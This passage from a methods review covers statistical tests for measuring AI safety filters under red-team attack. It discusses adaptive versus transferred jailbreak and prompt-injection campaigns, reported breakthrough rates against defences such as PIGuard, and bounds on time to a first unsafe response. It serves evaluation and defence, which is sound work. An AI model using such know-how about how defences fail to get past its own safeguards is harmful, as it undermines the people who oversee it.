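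The improvement depends on how much the two filters' weaknesses overlap. If the results on A and B were unrelated, about 45 attacks would succeed against only one filter, split 30 to 15, and the probability would be just under 4%. Pairing would then not improve precision, though it would still balance the effort. Slight variations on one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so the team should count them as one pair.

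The team can choose each new attack based on earlier results, as long as it runs every attack against both filters and does not tailor any attack to either one. It can also check the tally along the way if it uses a sequential test of the kind covered in the next section.

### The problem with shared attacks

An attacker who develops an attack against A and then sends it to B learns whether the attack transfers, but not how B would fare against someone who had studied B. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another system, and treat this as a condition that a measurement has to specify. A shared set may therefore contain direct attacks on one defence and transfer attacks on the other.

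This can produce a large false gain. Suppose two filters are equally strong and have unrelated weaknesses, so that any attack has a 40% chance of breaking each. A developer collects 100 attacks that broke the old filter and sends them to the new one, which blocks 60. Because the old filter failed on all 100, the new one seems to have fixed most of the old filter's weaknesses. Replaying old successful attacks after an update is a sensible way to check that known weaknesses have been fixed, but it cannot show that the new filter is stronger.

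Competition data show how much results depend on which model the attacks were found on. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model, but did not transfer to any closed model. The closed models would get a perfect score on a test made up of those attacks. For the larger replay described earlier, they took at most nine successful attacks from each combination of model and scenario, which limits the imbalance. The strongest models still contributed fewer attacks, because players had broken them less often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the earlier Gray Swan competition, replayed attacks succeeded most often on the model they were designed for. Attacks found on some models, including OpenAI's o3, also transferred better than attacks found on others.

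A team can reduce this bias by using only attacks it found on other defences, or by using equal numbers of attacks found on A and on B. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still misses any weakness that the team would find only by tailoring its effort to a particular defence.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much fixed attacks can miss. They tested ten defences for AI agents across five models, first with a standard set of attacks and then with a program that tailored its attacks to each defended agent within a small budget. The program's only feedback was whether each attack had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the standard attacks' success rate near zero, but the tailored attacks got through four of them. Against one of the four, a filter called PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. The fifth defence, Progent, withstood the tailored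 attacks. The standard attacks hardly distinguished PIGuard from Progent, although PIGuard was clearly more vulnerable to an attacker who adapted.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a larger effect from stronger attackers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve defences whose published attack success rates were near zero.

### Discovery first, then a fresh comparison

The team can answer this objection by dividing its work into two stages. In the first, it can follow up successful attacks, probe defences that have survived or act on a hunch, because it will not use this stage to compare defences. Each successful attack still proves that a defence can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and regard it as a legitimate purpose of red teaming. In the second stage, the team measures the gain in robustness.

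1. Freeze both defences, the judge, the attack method, the budget and the measure of success.
2. Start a new campaign against each defence, with no memory of earlier attacks on it. Let each campaign adapt to its own target.
3. Give every campaign the same budget, and alternate between the defences so that both face the same conditions.
4. Count only the second stage's results in the comparison.

Each defence then faces attacks designed for it, and attackers get equal practice against both. Ma and colleagues' program comes close to this because it runs the same small number of rounds against each defended agent. However, it returns the attack that scored best during the search, and the best of several scores is partly due to luck, so a team reporting that attack's success rate should measure it again on new cases.

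Starting each campaign fresh is harder than giving campaigns equal budgets. If the team spent most of its discovery stage on A, its methods may suit A better, so new testers or a reset automated attacker are preferable. If campaigns begin from a list of known attacks, the list should contain equal numbers found on A and on B.

Because rankings can change with the budget, the team should choose one that a real attacker could afford, and preferably report results at several.

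By Kaur's standard, each adaptive campaign is a single trial, so the comparison needs many campaigns. Suppose ten campaigns run against each of two defences, and eight break defence A while three break defence B. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The team can recover some of the advantage of pairing by sharing attack goals instead of attacks. For example, it could run a fresh, tailored campaign against each defence for each of 40 goals. If the campaigns achieve 12 goals only against A and 3 only against B, the p-value is about 3.5%. This still treats the goals as independent, so they should differ enough that success on one does little to predict success on another.

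However, discovery leaves fewer attempts for testing the filters. If the team in the running example spent 100 of its 200 attempts on discovery, it would have 50 left for each filter. Even if those attempts were independent, its chance of detecting the true 15-point gain would fall from a little over 60% to a little over a third.

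## Tests that stay valid however effort is moved

Setting a threshold by simulation requires a written allocation rule, and replaying the allocation also requires the probability of each choice. Many red teams have neither, because people decide where to attack next and when to stop. An e-process, a running measure of evidence, can limit false positives without either.

### Evidence as a bet

Like many papers in this field, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains the method through a gambler who doubts the null hypothesis. Before each result, the gambler buys a ticket at a price equal to its average payout if the null is true. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by the payout divided by the price, and the new total is staked on the next result. If the null is true, no betting strategy gains on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the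 null.

An e-process is a total of this kind. It starts at 1, never falls below zero, and averages at most 1 under the null no matter when the tester stops. The tester rejects the null if the total reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the null is true and the tester plans to stop as soon as the total reaches 20. If more than 5% of tests reached 20, those tests alone would bring the average final total above 20 × 5% = 1, but by definition that average can be at most 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the general result, known as Ville's inequality.

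The argument requires each bet to be fair or unfavourable under the null, given everything that has happened so far. It doesn't matter how the team chose the next attack, or why it stopped. By contrast, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation, and never gives up, is certain to reject a true null eventually.

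### Testing a claimed block rate

Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks at least 95% of attempts, and the red team suspects that the true figure is nearer 85%. The team multiplies its evidence after each attempt by the probability of the result at an 85% block rate, divided by its probability at 95%:

- a break multiplies the evidence by 0.15/0.05 = 3
- a block multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895.

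At a true block rate of 95%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher block rate it loses on average.

Four breaks and ten blocks give 3⁴ × 0.895¹⁰ = 26.6, which is above 20, so the team can reject the claim. Three breaks and ten blocks give only 8.9. The team may then keep attacking, stop, or resume next week, without any adjustment.

This freedom means that the test needs more evidence to reject. If the team had fixed a test of 13 attempts in advance, three breaks would have given an ordinary p-value of about 2.5% and a rejection. The threshold of 20 is also stricter than necessary when the budget is limited. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) identifies three causes of this extra strictness, which can push the real error rate below 5%. One is overshoot, which occurs because the evidence often jumps past 20 instead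 of landing on it, as it did here.

The same bet works when the team moves between defences. The team keeps a separate total for each defence and changes it only when attacking that defence, so switching to another defence cannot increase it. With five defences, each test has its own 5% risk of a false rejection. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%.

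Separate totals for two filters do not show which one is stronger. If the team rejects the 95% claim for filter A but not for filter B, B may be stronger, or the team may have attacked B less.

A rejection is evidence only against the null that every attempt had at least a 95% chance of being blocked, whatever came before it. If attackers learn a trick near the end of the test that works 30% of the time, the null becomes false at that point, even if the filter's average block rate over the whole test is still above 95%. Repeating one successful attack can push the total past 20 within a few attempts, which shows only that this attack works. A team that wants to test a block rate across many attack goals must draw a new goal for each attempt. A judge that records 15% of blocks as breaks would also make the evidence grow against a perfect filter as fast as against one that really fails 15%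 of the time.

The choice of 85% affects how quickly the team gets an answer, but not the error rate. If the true block rate is 85%, the evidence reaches 20 after about 50 attempts on average. If it is 90%, the claim is still false, but the test needs more than 300 attempts on average. At 93%, the evidence tends to shrink, and the team has less than a one in four chance of ever rejecting the claim.

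### Two opposing hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues apply this method to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results. Such audits often have only 10 to 50 cases, and nobody fixes the number in advance. The researchers use two null hypotheses to define what such an audit can establish.

The null hypothesis is that the AI system has no failure mode, meaning no subgroup that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a target. At each step the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. The evidence then grows or shrinks as in the filter example, and the system fails the audit if the evidence reaches 20.

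The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will succeed, meaning that within a budget of m observations the auditor will find a failing subgroup and choose only failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting this null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The system can fail at any time, but a test has little chance of passing it early. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the m-th observation, any test of the auditor's null that limits false positives to α has power of at most α. With a 5% limit, such a test would pass a deserving system early at most 5% of the time.

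The proof compares two audits that are identical through observation m − 1. In the first, the auditor finds a failing subgroup at observation m and keeps sampling it, while in the second the auditor never finds one. No test can distinguish the audits before observation m, so a test that often passed the second system before then would wrongly pass the first equally often.

The auditor therefore starts the second bet at observation m, and this time correct answers increase the evidence. Suppose the target is 85%, the budget is 40, and the auditor bets on a true score of 95%. Each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.118, and each error divides it by three. A system that makes no errors passes after 27 answers, so the earliest it can pass is observation 66.

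Both tests can use the threshold of 20 without a correction for running two tests. If the system has no failure mode, the auditor cannot find one, so the two null hypotheses are never both true and at most one can be falsely rejected. Zhou and colleagues compare the two tests to the stopping boundaries that clinical trials use to declare a treatment effective or futile.

Both nulls can be false, however. A system may have a failure mode that a weak auditor never finds, and it would then correctly pass the audit without being robust. An auditor is consistent if, whenever a failing subgroup exists, its choices eventually settle on failing subgroups. Another theorem shows that, with a consistent auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, and passing the audit then certifies that the system has no failure mode. Random sampling combined with a model that learns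 to predict scores can meet this condition, as can some bandit algorithms. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly an auditor settles on failing subgroups, so with a budget of 40 its guarantee is an ideal to aim for.

### What happened in the experiments

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on three sets of data, with a budget of 40 observations before the second bet began.

| Data | Cases | Target score | Maximum observations | Repetitions |
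|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 448 questions, simulated scores | 85% | 250 | 100 per setting |
| Clinical notes | 2,268 extracted items, checked against human labels | 83% | 400 | 40 |
| Bird photographs | 11,788 images, simulated scores | 85% | 250 | 40 |

In the GPQA experiment, the simulated system had a deliberate weakness in chemistry. Its accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the most severe version and 60–77% in the mildest, while its accuracy in biology and physics was at least 85%. The adaptive auditor did not know the subject of any question. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict which ones the system would get wrong, then sampled from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy. When no group's predicted accuracy was low enough, it explored.

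They also compared four ways of betting. The simplest is to bet on one fixed failure rate, as in the filter example. The second is to estimate the rate from earlier results. The other two add a way to cope with a slow start. If a red team's first 20 attempts on the filter are all blocked, the evidence falls to 0.11, and the team then needs five straight breaks, instead of three, to reach 20. To avoid this, the auditor can divide the initial stake among many bets that start at different times, so that some of the money is still unused when the auditor finds a weakness.

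The version that combined both improvements detected failure modes most often. Adaptive auditors did much better than auditors who sampled evenly across known subgroups or fixed their strategy in advance. An auditor who knew the weakness from the start needed about 15 to 25 observations. No method reported a weakness when there was none.

The auditors with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode. These passes were correct under the auditor's null hypothesis, because those auditors were not going to find the failure. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for robustness. The stronger auditors also needed more observations to pass a sound system, because they kept finding the questions that were hardest for it.

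The clinical notes came from a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor again learned to concentrate on weak categories, and the same betting method detected the failure most often. The bird photographs gave similar results. On GPQA, changing the budget from 40 to 10 or 70 barely changed how the methods compared.

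All the auditors were programs, and Zhou and colleagues leave audits by people, or by people working with AI agents, to later research. The limit on false positives holds no matter who chooses the cases, but the chance of finding a weakness depends on who chooses them.

### Limits for red teams

The audit's minimum subgroup size is the main obstacle to using it for red-teaming. If a filter fails on one phrasing in 100,000 and blocks everything else, it has no failure mode in Zhou and colleagues' sense, yet an attacker who finds that phrasing will succeed every time. The minimum matters even for ordinary inputs. Each of the 28 categories of clinical information made up only 3.6% of the items, so the category with 58% agreement was too small to count by itself. The system had a failure mode because 11 categories fell below the target and together were large enough.

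A red team could still use optimised attacks in the bet, but these are not random draws from a large subgroup. A rejection would therefore support only the claim from the filter example, that some attempt had a better chance of success than the developer said. Zhou and colleagues give a similar warning about test cases that an auditor writes or generates. A failure on such a case may belong to a subgroup smaller than the minimum size, and a pass applies only to the generator's version of the inputs.

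The audit also does not estimate average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases on purpose. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) gives a method for estimating a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. The method runs a separate bet against every possible value of that average. The values whose bets have not yet reached 1/α form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true average throughout the test with probability 1 − α. The evaluator can choose questions adaptively and stop at any time.

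This requires every question to have a known, positive chance of selection at each step, so people can't choose questions by judgement. Small chances also slow the test because they limit how much the evaluator may stake. If the least likely question has a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the largest stake allowed on the average being above 85% falls to about a sixth of what uniform sampling allows. In some of Hsu and Shekhar's experiments, uniform sampling narrowed the range faster than the adaptive rules did.

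Some adaptive stopping rules do not limit false positives. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian method that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions. This is useful for measuring a model, but a developer who wants to claim a difference between two filters needs a rule that controls how often such claims are false, and stopping once estimates are precise does not by itself do that.

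### Comparing two defences on shared attacks

A bet can also compare two filters if the team sends every attack to both, as in the paired design described earlier. Attacks that have the same result on both filters leave the evidence unchanged. When the results differ, the team stakes half its evidence on B:

- if the attack breaks only A, B wins and the evidence is multiplied by 1.5
- if it breaks only B, B loses and the evidence is multiplied by 0.5.

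Eight straight wins give 1.5⁸ = 25.6, enough to reject the null. Seven give 17.1.

The null hypothesis is that, given everything so far, an attack that breaks exactly one filter is equally likely to break either. The average multiplier is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. If B is the weaker filter, the average is below 1, so the test also limits false claims in that case. McNemar's exact test, the standard test for paired results, also assumes equal chances under the null. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare AI systems on 635 rules, counting only the rules on which two systems disagree. But the test assumes that nobody used the running tally to decide when to stop.

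In the earlier example with 100 shared attacks, B won 20 disagreements and lost 5, so the evidence ends at 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁵ = 104, well past the threshold. When the filters' weaknesses were unrelated, B won 30 and lost 15, and McNemar's test gave a probability just under 4%. The evidence in that case ends at only 5.9, and even the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, would have raised it to 12.8, still below the threshold. McNemar's test is therefore the better choice for a team that is sure it will send exactly 100 attacks and look at the results once.

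The bet is more useful when a result is close. In the example with tailored campaigns on 40 shared goals, B won 12 disagreements and lost 3, which puts the evidence at 16.2. The team can add more goals, and if B wins the next disagreement, the evidence rises to 24.3. With McNemar's test, extending the campaign because the result was nearly significant would raise the false-positive rate.

Staking half the evidence works well when B's advantage is large. If B wins fewer than about 63% of disagreements, the evidence tends to shrink even if B is stronger. A smaller stake would help, and the team may change the stake between attacks as long as it does so before seeing the next result. It cannot run several bets and report only the best, but it can average them, because an average of e-processes is itself an e-process. A team that doesn't know which filter is stronger can split its starting evidence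 equally between bets on each, and it then needs ten straight wins instead of eight.

The test stays valid even if attackers improve while it runs, as long as their progress makes both filters equally easier to break. Near-duplicate attacks and attacks developed on only one filter are still a problem, as they are in any comparison that runs the same attacks on both filters.

Concentrating on the attacks that succeed early can also mislead. Two filters, A and B, may be equal on average but weak against different kinds of attack. If the team mostly sends the kind that breaks A, the evidence for B will grow. Rejecting equality is correct for those attacks, but it doesn't show that B is stronger overall. To support an overall claim, the team should draw each attack at random from a mixture it fixed beforehand, though it can still stop at any time.

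With several candidate filters, the team can run a separate bet for each one against the baseline. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes earlier work on merging functions, which combine sequential tests from several arms into one valid test. One simple method is to average the totals. An average of 20 shows that at least one candidate beats the baseline, but not which one. To identify a specific candidate while keeping the same 5% limit across all four, the team needs a total of 80 for that candidate.

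### Bounds on the time to a first break

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to divide a testing budget when many tests end before the model gives an unsafe response. It defines time-to-unsafe-sampling as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The method predicts a lower bound on this number for each new prompt. With a 90% target, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the bound for about 90% of prompts.

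Unsafe responses may be too rare to see within the budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and the method borrows from the survival analysis they use to handle it.

1. Train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, use the prediction to choose a number of responses worth generating.
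3. Generate up to that number with a known probability, and otherwise skip the prompt.
4. Weight each tested prompt by one divided by its probability, so that it also represents similar prompts that were skipped.
5. Adjust the predictions until the weighted share of prompts that fail before their bound is at most 10%.

The probabilities in step 3 are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses each prompt needs, which keeps the average weight as low as the budget allows. Suppose one prompt needs 100 responses, another needs 400, and the budget is 300 responses on average. The team tests the first prompt every time and the second prompt half the time, and counts the second prompt double when it is tested.

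Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text, using a small Llama model and about 30 million responses. The method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. A simpler allocation that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds when the budget was small, and uncalibrated predictions were too cautious.

The allocation can adapt to the prompt but not to the responses seen so far, because a team that gave up early on prompts that looked safe would invalidate the calibration. Responses to the same prompt may still depend on one another, so the method allows for an attacker who revises each attempt.

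Feldman and Romano, two of the same researchers, study jailbreaks over long conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). Their method, DAPRO, allocates the budget dynamically and still gives valid bounds. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) builds on both papers with PROBE, a method for tasks that arrive one at a time. The results of earlier tasks influence both the bound for the next task and the probability of running it. PROBE keeps that probability above a fixed minimum and uses it to weight the results, much as the inverse-probability method does for block rates. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE's bounds were tighter than those of a simpler calibrated method and came closer to the 90% target.

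PROBE gives an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, which is less useful when the defence is strong. If attackers can never achieve more than a tenth of their goals, no finite upper bound can cover 90% of those goals. A lower bound still works in that case and is also closer to what a developer wants to claim.

Both guarantees hold on average, over new prompts for Davidov and colleagues and over the stream of tasks for Lotan and colleagues. Neither covers a subgroup chosen afterwards. If a developer advertises only the prompts with the highest lower bounds, the 90% guarantee no longer applies, for the same reason that the highest block rate among several filters tends to be an overestimate. Both methods also assume that the automatic judge's verdicts are correct. Comparing two filters requires a further test that neither method provides, because a higher bound for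 one may reflect a better prediction model or a larger budget.
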